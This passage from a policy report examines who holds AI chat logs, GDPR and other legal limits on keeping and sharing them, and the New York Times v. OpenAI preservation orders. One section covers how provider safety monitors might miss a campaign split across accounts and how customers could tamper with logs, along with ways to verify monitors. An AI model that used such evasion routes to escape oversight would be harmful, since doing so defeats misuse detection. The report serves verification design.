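The table compares these arrangements but omits the exceptions for images of child sexual abuse, legal duties, and text that a provider flags and keeps.

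| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who holds the keys | Who may read the text | What an inspector could obtain, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day log for Covered Models | Anthropic, or AWS or Google for customers of their services | The provider, or the customer if it is eligible and chooses to | A few approved reviewers, for example after a flag | About 30 days of text and the record of staff access, from the provider |
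| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | The customer | The customer | The customer's staff | Text and Safety Cases, from the customer |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it | Text and full alerts from the customer; category and severity from OpenAI |
| Private Retention | OpenAI | The customer, according to the August preview | OpenAI's staff, only if the law requires it | Probably flagged and sampled text, from OpenAI, perhaps with the customer's key |
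| Plain ZDR | Nobody, unless the customer keeps its own log | Nobody, or the customer | The customer's staff, if there is a log | Classifier results from the provider; text only if the customer chose to keep it |

### Inspecting a log that the customer holds

The usefulness of a customer-held log depends on who the suspect is. It works well when a criminal has stolen a company's credentials and used them to plan an attack, because the company is a victim and has good reason to preserve the evidence. Its security team gets the alert, can read the conversations at once and can give them to the police.

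A dishonest employee is a harder case. The employer will usually want to cooperate, but it may also want to avoid embarrassment or a fine. The employee might be an administrator who can delete files from the storage account.

The arrangement is much weaker if the customer itself is the suspect. The customer knows about the alert, has the text and controls who can see it. It could delete the text before the inspector arrived, or claim that a fault in its storage settings had stopped the log from working.

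This last case matters most for an agreement between states. Suppose two governments agreed not to use AI to find weaknesses in each other's power grids. The most likely violator would be an intelligence agency or one of its contractors. If it used a commercial model under one of these designs, its logs would sit in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys and probably protected by secrecy laws. The other government would have no more evidence than under plain ZDR, except for any safety signals the provider held and was willing to disclose.

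A domestic regulator is better placed to obtain these logs. Banking supervisors, for example, can often already demand records from the banks they supervise. If the bank in Seoul from the earlier example held its own log, it would have records to give the Korean regulator. Its staff could also supply context, such as a contract for security testing.

Customer-held logs are also harder to search because each customer holds its own. To find out whether any customer had asked about a certain type of explosive, an inspector would have to send a demand to every customer, perhaps in dozens of countries, whereas a provider-held log could be checked with one search. If the customers keep only 30 days of text, some of the relevant files would be deleted before the last company replied.

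Scattered logs also make it harder to detect a campaign that uses several customers' accounts. An attacker with stolen credentials from five companies might leave a fifth of the evidence with each. OpenAI lists coordination between accounts among the risks that require new safeguards, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its announcement whether its monitor can combine evidence from different customers' logs. OpenAI could compare the safety signals from the five companies, but five separate warnings about "cyber" activity would be weak evidence of a single attacker, because many unrelated customers probably trigger such warnings every week.

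An inspector could check whether a customer had deleted part of its log by comparing the log with the provider's billing data, which includes token counts. If the provider had charged a bank for 40,000 requests in a month and the bank's storage contained 31,000, the bank would have to explain the difference. This comparison would not detect a customer that had replaced an incriminating conversation with a harmless one of similar length. To detect such a replacement, the provider would need to have kept a cryptographic fingerprint of each record. The cloud companies also sell storage that prevents files from being deleted before a set date, and a regulator could require customers to use it.

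All of this applies to only part of the market. Anthropic's retention rule does not cover its older models, which customers can still use under plain ZDR. Anthropic also keeps no text from customers in the temporary ZDR scheme for Fable. Companies that find even the new designs too intrusive can run open-weight models on their own machines.

### The dispute over whether anyone can trust the monitors

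The companies' main argument is that customer-held logs let them monitor work that they would otherwise not see, or that would go to a competitor. The customers' behaviour supports this, since businesses that had declined to use Fable 5 were giving up one of the most capable models available, and so presumably had serious objections to the 30-day rule.

Many large organisations have welcomed the alternative. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, as saying that the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection. Sharma belongs to a group that helped design the system, and Anthropic chose which endorsements to publish. These endorsements are good evidence that banks will accept the design, but they are not evidence of how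 much misuse it catches.

Gogia thinks the technology is feasible, since security companies have worked with indirect indicators for a generation, but that verifying it is difficult. Gogia also warns businesses not to treat Private Safety Processing as a forensic record, which OpenAI has never claimed it to be. Under ZDR, the customer, rather than the provider, is responsible for investigating an incident and for having kept enough evidence.

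DeepLearning.AI is more critical. It points out that a promise that employees cannot see the data does not mean the company's systems cannot. The provider's own software has to unlock and read the text, wherever the customer stores it. Neither company had disclosed the criteria its software uses to judge activity unsafe, and neither had published an independent audit by early September. A provider could therefore widen its monitoring without the customer knowing.

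A customer such as a bank would want proof that the monitor sends out nothing except the alert, while an inspector would want proof that it covered all the traffic and would have recognised the forbidden use. The customer's own access log could provide part of this proof by recording which files the monitor opened, but it could not show what the monitor did with them.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for September, and its guide now refers customers to one. Anthropic has published a white paper on the security of its original 30-day log. Such papers can explain a design in detail, but outsiders still have to trust that the company's servers run the software described.

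Remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software it is running, could reduce the need for that trust. Sai Deep Tetali leads the team that builds OpenAI's privacy infrastructure. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can give stronger guarantees than a written policy and that outsiders can audit them. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are hard because a provider has to change its detection software as attackers change their methods, and somebody would have to approve each new version.

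Even perfect attestation would identify the software without measuring how well it works. A regulator could measure that directly by asking a willing customer to run a fake campaign through its account, with harmless-looking requests spread over several weeks, and seeing whether an alert appeared. The regulator would not need access to the provider's code or to any real user's conversations. The provider could not prepare for the test if it did not know which customer was taking part.

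OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. If they examine Private Safety Processing and publish the results, a regulator would have some independent evidence of how often the monitor misses a campaign.

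## How privacy law limits keeping and sharing logs

Privacy law is one reason providers delete logs, though it leaves them more freedom than many people think. The main European law is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It covers personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it applies even to providers outside the EU if they offer their models to people in it. A company that breaks its basic principles can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

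A chat log contains a lot of personal data. It is linked to a user's account, and the text often describes other people, such as a colleague whose email the user pasted in. Some entries, such as a block of source code, may not relate to anyone. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, covers such mixed datasets in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, a company must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles the personal and non-personal parts separately.

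### The claim that the GDPR requires zero retention

Article 5 of the GDPR allows AI providers to keep data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for the providers' purposes. The Irish regulator's *How long should personal data be held* confirms that the GDPR sets no specific periods, and the ICO, the British regulator, gives the same advice about the UK's version of the law. Providers therefore chose the 30-day period themselves.

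Three principles in Article 5 of the GDPR restrict how a provider can keep and use logs. Purpose limitation requires the provider to collect data for a specified purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one. Data minimisation allows it to process only the data it needs for that purpose, and storage limitation requires it to delete or anonymise the data once the purpose no longer requires it. A provider can defend keeping logs for 30 days by arguing that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests.

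That defence may get weaker, because a provider that can detect the same misuse with short safety signals or a log that the customer holds will struggle to show that it needs its own copy of the text. The GDPR does not require ZDR today, but better privacy technology could shorten the retention period that counts as necessary. Even reading a prompt for two seconds is processing, so the GDPR still applies to a provider that uses ZDR.

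The French regulator CNIL (2021) recommended that organisations keep security logs for between six months and a year, much longer than 30 days. It reasoned that an organisation needs these logs to detect intrusions, but that a very large store of them would attract attackers and tempt staff to misuse it. IAPP's *CNIL releases draft recommendation on retention of traceability data* notes an exception where a legal obligation requires a longer period.

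The CNIL's recommendation was meant for records of who did what on a computer system, which are closer to metadata than to the text of a conversation. A provider could cite the recommendation to justify keeping account names, times and network addresses for a year, but it would need a stronger argument to keep chats that long.

Past fines give AI providers little further guidance on retention. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but mainly over its legal basis for processing personal data, its transparency and its age checks, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. A closer precedent is the French regulator's €800,000 fine against the messaging service Discord in 2022, imposed partly because Discord had no written retention policy and still held more than two million French accounts that nobody had used for three years.

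### Controllers and processors

The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, while a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An AI provider is the controller for its own consumer chatbot. But if an insurer builds a claims assistant on a hosted model, the insurer is the controller and the model's provider is usually its processor.

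A processor cannot decide on its own to keep the data for a new purpose. Article 28 binds it to the customer's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. *The impact of the GDPR on the retention of personal data* (Long and Shankar, 2016) points out that the contract must also require the processor to delete or return the data when the service ends. A processor that ignores these limits and uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller and needs its own legal basis.

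It is hard to tell whether the provider is a controller or a processor for the abuse-monitoring log. The provider keeps the log to enforce its own rules, which looks like a controller's decision, even if the contract calls the provider a processor. In guidelines on blockchain, the EDPB (2026) advises that these roles depend on the facts of the service and the relationships between the parties when no law assigns them. If the provider is a controller for this log, the insurer is disclosing claims data to an independent company and has to justify the disclosure. Zero data retention (ZDR) removes much of this problem, so regulated businesses have a good reason to ask for it.

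### A treaty organisation asks for two years of logs

Suppose a group of governments, including the EU's members, signs a treaty against using AI to develop biological weapons and sets up an organisation in Vienna to check compliance. A provider with its European headquarters in Dublin keeps all chats for 30 days to detect abuse. The treaty organisation asks the provider to keep the chats for two years and hand them over. If the provider agreed, it would hold about 24 times as much text at any moment.

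No EU or national law yet puts the treaty into effect. The table gives the likely position at each step.

| Step | Allowed now | Needs a new EU or national law | Barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping chats longer (Articles 5 and 6) | Flagged chats that the provider still needs | All chats, for the treaty's purposes | Keeping chats in case somebody wants them one day |
| Sensitive subjects (Article 9) | Text covered by an exception, such as explicit consent | Keeping the text for a substantial public interest | Relying only on the provider's legitimate interests |
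| Requests for erasure (Articles 17 and 23) | Refusing when the provider needs the chat for a legal claim | Refusing because the treaty requires the record | Refusing without an exception |
| Business customers' chats (Article 28) | Keeping them on the customer's lawful instructions | Keeping them against the customer's wishes | Keeping them merely because the treaty organisation asked |
| Handing chats over (Articles 44 to 49) | Anonymous totals, and perhaps single urgent cases | Regular deliveries | Obeying a foreign order without an agreement or another ground for transfer |

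The provider collected the chats to detect abuse of its own service. Searching them for weapons research is close to that purpose, but few users would expect the provider to send every conversation to an international inspector. Without the users' consent or a suitable law, sending them would probably be incompatible with the original purpose.

The provider also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. For the 30-day log, it would probably rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. The same basis might justify keeping flagged chats for two years, and Anthropic already reserves the right to keep flagged text for that long. However, this basis is very unlikely to justify a two-year log of chats from millions of people who aren't suspected of anything.

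A legal obligation would be a firmer basis, but under Article 6 of the GDPR it has to come from EU law or the law of a member state, so a request from a treaty body in Vienna would not be enough. A treaty concluded by the EU might be enough if its terms were sufficiently precise. Otherwise, legislators could pass a law that sets the storage period and names the bodies that may receive the data, much as the EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. The law would also have to be proportionate. The EU Court of Justice has rejected laws that made telecoms companies keep records about everyone, so a rule that all chats be kept for two years could fail in court.

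The provider is also not allowed to keep chats now just in case inspectors need them under a future treaty. Thomas Helbing's *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, concludes that a company may not hold data in reserve for unspecified future purposes. Inspectors will therefore often find that evidence from before a treaty took effect has been deleted, even if the provider would have been willing to share it.

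Article 5 allows longer storage, with safeguards, solely for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest. This might help the treaty organisation if it only wanted to know what share of requests concerned dangerous pathogens, but not if it wanted to identify offenders.

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, religion, politics and sex lives. Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing such data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests are not an exception. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice ruled that the ban covers a whole batch of data if it contains even one sensitive item, the company cannot separate the items when it collects them, and no exception applies.

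A provider cannot know in advance what its users will type, so this ruling could cast doubt even on the existing 30-day log. A new law could rely on the exception for a substantial public interest, but legislators would have to include specific safeguards. They might require software to remove medical details before an inspector reads a conversation.

A suspect could ask the provider to erase an incriminating chat. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the provider may refuse if it needs the chat for a legal claim or if EU or national law requires it to keep the chat. Legislators could also use Article 23 to limit people's rights, for instance by letting the provider preserve records without telling the suspect. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Restrictions on Data Subject Rights Under GDPR* lists national security, defence and public security among the permitted aims for such limits.

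Such a law must be clear and precise and must indicate when the restriction applies, according to *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Restrictions on Data Subjects Rights Under GDPR* (Ravia and Hammer, 2021). Article 23 does not create a duty to keep anything, so a government that used it only to suspend the right of erasure would still need a separate legal basis for the two-year log.

Articles 44 to 49 of the GDPR restrict transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU and to international organisations. The Vienna organisation counts as an international organisation, even though it is based in the EU, because several countries created it by agreement. According to Mondaq's *EDPB Publishes Final Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfer of Personal Data*, a transfer includes making data available without transmitting it. Letting the organisation's inspectors read chats on a screen in Dublin would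 therefore probably count as a transfer.

The European Commission could allow transfers by deciding that the organisation protects data adequately. It made its first such decision for an international organisation, the European Patent Organisation, in 2025. A binding agreement with safeguards could also allow transfers. Article 49 permits some transfers for important reasons of public interest recognised in EU or national law. This exception might cover an urgent request about one suspected weapons project, but it would not cover monthly transfers of everyone's chats.

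Article 48 concerns demands from the courts and authorities of other countries. It would matter if an American or Chinese regulator, rather than the treaty organisation, asked the provider in Dublin for records. Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board adopted guidelines on data transfers* reports the EDPB's view that such an order cannot be directly enforced in the EU unless an international agreement supports it. The provider could still comply voluntarily if it had a legal basis and another ground for the transfer. A verification treaty could remove the obstacle by expressly giving foreign inspectors the power to demand records.

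A less intrusive option would be for a national regulator to search the logs in Ireland and send the treaty organisation in Vienna only the result, such as "no matching requests in March". Legislators would still have to authorise the search, but no chats would leave the provider. The treaty organisation would have to trust the Irish regulator, which might be difficult if another government suspected Ireland of protecting an important employer.

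### Pseudonymised and hashed logs

The treaty organisation might offer to accept logs without names. The provider would then pseudonymise the logs by replacing each account name with a code and keeping the table that links codes to accounts. Whether the coded log is still personal data depends partly on who holds it.

The leading case, *EDPS v SRB*, arose from the 2017 rescue of a failed Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, then had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors. It invited their comments, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match a code to a name. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their data.

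On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice overturned a lower court's judgment that had favoured the SRB. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, and that coded data is not always personal data for the recipient. But it also held that the controller must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the recipient can later identify them.

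The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the ruling also matters for private companies, because the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same words as that regulation.

A prompt that gives the user's opinion of a politician or a manager is much like a comment sent to the SRB, so it relates to its author even without a name. The provider would have to tell users about the treaty organisation when it collected their chats, even if the organisation could never identify them. The log would stay personal data for the provider because it holds the table.

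Whether the treaty organisation holds personal data depends on its powers. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, data is anonymous for a particular holder only if the chance of identifying anybody is insignificant. If the holder has a legal way to obtain the information needed to identify people, it must treat this as a realistic means of identification. An inspector with the power to demand the table of names would therefore hold personal data from the start. Without that power, the inspector might hold anonymous data but could not find out who had broken the rule.

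A contract in which the organisation promised never to identify anyone would not solve this. The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, because the parties can change or ignore it. It also advises against relying on a recipient's lack of motive to identify people. The provider also could not avoid the GDPR by hiring a company to search the coded logs, because that company would be a processor and would have to assess the data from the controller's point of view.

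The text of a chat may also identify someone, since a job title, a village and a rare illness mentioned in the same conversation could together point to one person. The EDPB warns that detailed records about individuals are generally easier to re-identify. Removing account names from a chat log would therefore rarely make it anonymous, though a table showing only the number of flagged requests per country might well be.

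A hash is a fixed-length string that software calculates from data, and the same input always produces the same string. If a provider replaced every user's phone number with its hash, anyone with the hashes could still recover the numbers by hashing a list of guesses and looking for matches. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers in ten seconds.

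Adding a long random value, called a salt, before hashing prevents this as long as the salt stays secret. The EDPB still regards the result as personal data while the provider keeps the original and the salt. Once the provider has deleted the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, if the method is sound and the salt has not leaked. Encrypted chats also remain personal data. A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint that can later prove that a record has not changed. Under a suitable scheme, it becomes useless once the provider deletes the original and the secret value needed to check it.

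The privacy rule conflicts with the inspector's needs because the inspector can use a fingerprint to check a record only while the record exists, and during that time the provider must treat the fingerprint as personal data. A provider that keeps fingerprints for two years but deletes chats after 30 days can prove very little about a chat from last year unless the customer kept a copy.

The law is less clear on whether a hash is personal data when its holder has never had the original. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the board for not explaining when hashing or encryption could make data anonymous after the SRB judgment. The board's anonymisation guidelines may settle the question. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October as the end of the public consultation, so a provider designing a system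 now has only the draft.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It included a narrower definition of personal data, under which information would not count as personal for one holder just because someone else could identify the individual. With that definition, providers could have shared coded logs with more confidence that the GDPR would not apply to the recipient.

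The member states rejected that change. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that on 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents their governments, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition. The position would instead add rules on pseudonymisation. A Council of the EU working paper from earlier in the year describes a new Article 29a, under which the EDPB would set criteria for when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people.

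Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament is expected to agree its own in February 2027. Its members must first settle many amendments, including more than 1,000 on privacy that the campaign group noyb analysed. Negotiations on a final text can start only after the Parliament has agreed its position, so the present GDPR will apply for some time.

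The reported changes would not set a retention period for chat logs, but they might affect retention indirectly. According to Rudl, the Council wants to let companies train AI on personal data where this is in their legitimate interest, while people keep a right to object. Training could give a provider a reason to keep chats long after it had finished checking them for abuse. An inspector could not simply search that training data, because searching for offenders would again be a new purpose.

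### Why customers ask for zero data retention

Customers also have reasons for ZDR that have little to do with the GDPR, so a new privacy law would remove only some of the objections to keeping logs.

| Reason | Typical source | Does it require the provider to store nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | GDPR | No, but the customer has to justify and control each copy |
| Commercial secrecy | Trade secret law and confidentiality agreements | Only if an agreement says so |
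| Professional secrecy and privilege | Criminal law, court rules and professional codes | Usually not, but storage increases the risk of disclosure |
| Health rules | HIPAA, the US health privacy law | No, if the provider signs a suitable agreement |
| Financial rules | Banking secrecy and rules on outsourcing | Usually not, and the bank may have to keep its own record |

Commercial secrets often contain no personal data. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, objected to the 30-day rule to keep its test secret, not to protect anyone's privacy. Trade secret law generally protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a manufacturer may worry about leaving designs in a provider's log. A verification law could override a confidentiality agreement, but customers would want proof that inspectors could not pass the designs to a competitor.

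In some legal systems, a lawyer who shows a privileged document to an outsider can end its protection. If prompts are stored for a month, an opponent could also demand them in court. German criminal law punishes doctors and lawyers who reveal their patients' or clients' secrets, but allows them to use outside service providers under certain conditions. These rules do not necessarily forbid a 30-day log, but a law firm may still prefer zero data retention (ZDR) to avoid arguing about the log later.

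American hospitals can use an AI provider under HIPAA if the provider signs a contract called a business associate agreement. The provider must return or destroy patient data when the contract ends, if feasible, so HIPAA allows some storage until then. Banks often have to keep records of their own business. A bank that asks for zero data retention may only want to hold the only copy itself, in which case an inspector may find the text in the bank's systems.

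Some objections are therefore about who holds the log, and others about whether it exists at all. Letting the customer hold the log could satisfy the bank, but it would not help the law firm much if the same opponent could demand the log from the firm.

### The United States, California and China

The United States has no general federal privacy law that limits how long a company may keep chats. Separate laws cover fields such as health, finance and children's data. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, so a provider that promised to delete chats after 30 days but secretly kept them for two years would run a serious risk of FTC action. A provider that openly changed its terms would have much more freedom to keep chats under federal law than under the GDPR.

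California's rules are closer to Europe's. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a covered business must tell people how long it intends to keep each category of personal information, or how it decides how long to keep it. It may not keep the information longer than reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed. People can ask a business to delete their information, with exceptions that include security and legal obligations. The law leaves businesses free to comply with other laws, so a federal statute requiring them to keep logs for two years would prevail.

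China's Personal Information Protection Law generally requires companies to keep personal information for the shortest time necessary, unless another law or regulation sets a different period. Article 41 forbids them to give information stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese authorities' approval. A Chinese provider that received the letter from Vienna would probably ask the government before answering. Other countries would therefore need China to accept a clear duty to grant access in the treaty itself. Otherwise, the Chinese government could decide which records the inspector saw when China was under inspection.

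## Laws and court orders that require logs to be kept, and the limits courts set

The GDPR lets a company keep personal data longer when another EU or national law requires it. Few laws anywhere yet require companies to keep AI conversations. The table lists the main rules in the EU, China and the United States.

| Rule | Who must keep records | What they must keep | Minimum period | Does it cover the text of conversations? |
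|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk systems | Events that help people trace how the system worked | 6 months, starting in December 2027 at the earliest | Not expressly |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Network logs | 6 months | Not expressly |
| China's labelling rules | AI services that supply content without a visible label | Who received the content, and related logs | 6 months | Not expressly |
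| US law on child abuse material | Online services that file a report | The contents of the report and its context | 1 year | Yes, if the text is part of either |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers | No usage logs | None | No |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. These systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that the records must help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and help its maker and users monitor it.

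Article 12 does not mention prompts or answers. A company that sells CV-ranking software could probably comply by recording the time, the software version, the applicant's reference number and the score. The Act lists the required log contents in detail only for systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition in a railway station. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

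*Article 19*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires the maker of a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use such a system, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*.

If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a hosted model, these duties fall on the firm and on the employers that use the tool. The company that runs the model normally has neither duty, so it can keep offering zero data retention (ZDR). An inspector would have to ask the software firm or the employer for the logs.

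None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also expand the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office, so it may be among the first inspectors to ask for such logs.

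Even in 2028, the Act will do little to help enforce a weapons treaty. It does not classify a general chatbot as high-risk merely because somebody could misuse it, and it excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

### China and the United States

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep relevant network logs for at least six months, but does not specify that these must include what users wrote. The country's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, add a narrower record-keeping duty. AI services must often put a visible label on content, and if a user asks for a version without it, the service must keep a record of who received that version for at least six months. Services must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata with the service's name or code and a reference number. If nobody had removed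 the hidden label from a suspicious video, an inspector could use it to find the company whose service produced the video.

A 2023 Chinese regulation on generative AI contains duties that may conflict. A service that finds a user doing something illegal must keep records and report the user to the authorities, but the service must not unlawfully keep prompts that could identify a user.

Since 2024, US law has required online services that report apparent child sexual abuse material to preserve the report's contents for a year, up from 90 days, along with reasonably accessible data that may provide context. The preserved material can include the text of a conversation. The law does not require services to search for child sexual abuse material, so it creates no record of conversations in which nobody noticed any.

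California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulate developers of the most powerful models but do not require usage logs. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's deadline normally runs from the discovery of the incident, so a developer that discovered in June that somebody had misused its model in March could report on time even though logs kept for the ordinary 30 days would already have been deleted.

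### The order to preserve deleted chats

The most important dispute about AI logs so far arose in a copyright case that The New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023. The Times alleged that OpenAI had copied its articles to train ChatGPT and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other publishers brought similar cases. The chat logs could show how often users received the publishers' articles, but OpenAI was deleting some of the logs.

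In January 2025 the publishers asked the federal court in New York to stop the deletions. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

Four months later, Wang still had no clear answer. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI, from then on, to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

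OpenAI argued that it already had tens of billions of conversations, and that the deleted ones would add nothing. This would be true if people deleted chats at random. In another *Order* (Wang, 2025) three days later, Wang repeated a hypothetical from the January hearing, in which a user finds a way around the newspaper's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. The remaining chats would then understate how often users got around the paywall.

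The same problem would affect an inspector checking for weapons research. Someone who has used a model for something forbidden has more reason than other users to delete the chat, so a sample of saved chats could make the model's use look more innocent than it was.

OpenAI appealed the order to District Judge Sidney Stein. In its objection in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI called the order unprecedented and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Stein upheld it on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it reasonable to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

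The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers using ZDR as exempt. At a hearing on 27 May, Judge Wang confirmed that Enterprise was excluded. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that Wang also stressed at the hearing that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public.

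OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs, which covered almost every consumer, ended on 26 September 2025 after the two sides reached an agreement. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the requests came from.

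### The order to hand over 20 million chats

The publishers also asked to read a sample of 120 million conversations from the logs, and OpenAI proposed 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew the 20 million at random from conversations dated December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise logs.

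OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample, and in November 2025 Wang ordered it to do so after removing identifying details. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) argued that people entrust ChatGPT with some of the most personal parts of their lives. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed in December, argued to Stein that disclosure on this scale was out of proportion to the needs of the case.

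Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Wang had relied on: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting how the evidence could be used through a protective order. Wang also thought that chats without any of the publishers' text could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

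Two parts of Stein's reasoning would help an inspector in an American court. Stein gave users' privacy less weight than it received in an earlier wiretap case, because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. Stein also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of disclosure. European courts are much stricter about requiring less intrusive alternatives.

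Removing identities also caused a dispute. According to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves, OpenAI used an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions in the version of the logs it produced in December 2025. Wang noted that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say it still hid some of their names and web addresses, which made searching harder. A treaty that relied on de-identified logs would need to specify in advance what the software may remove.

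In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and to agree with the publishers on how to protect users' identities. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes the order. The logs predate the filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In May OpenAI said the larger collection had been available for the publishers to inspect since April 2025.

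In July the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not readily search its logs, although it already had tools to do so. They also allege that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and replaced about 10 per cent of the sample because of deletions and processing errors. Their proposed penalties include barring OpenAI from relying on the sample and telling the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs.

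OpenAI disputes this account. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), OpenAI replied that the publishers want to avoid proving their case, and that it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on the evidence. OpenAI says in its own timeline, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, that it complied with the order to produce the 20 million chats and set up controls to stop the publishers from copying irrelevant ones.

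The court does not appear to have published a ruling on the penalties. In early November 2026, the parties were also still waiting for a ruling on whether to decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### What a legal hold can recover

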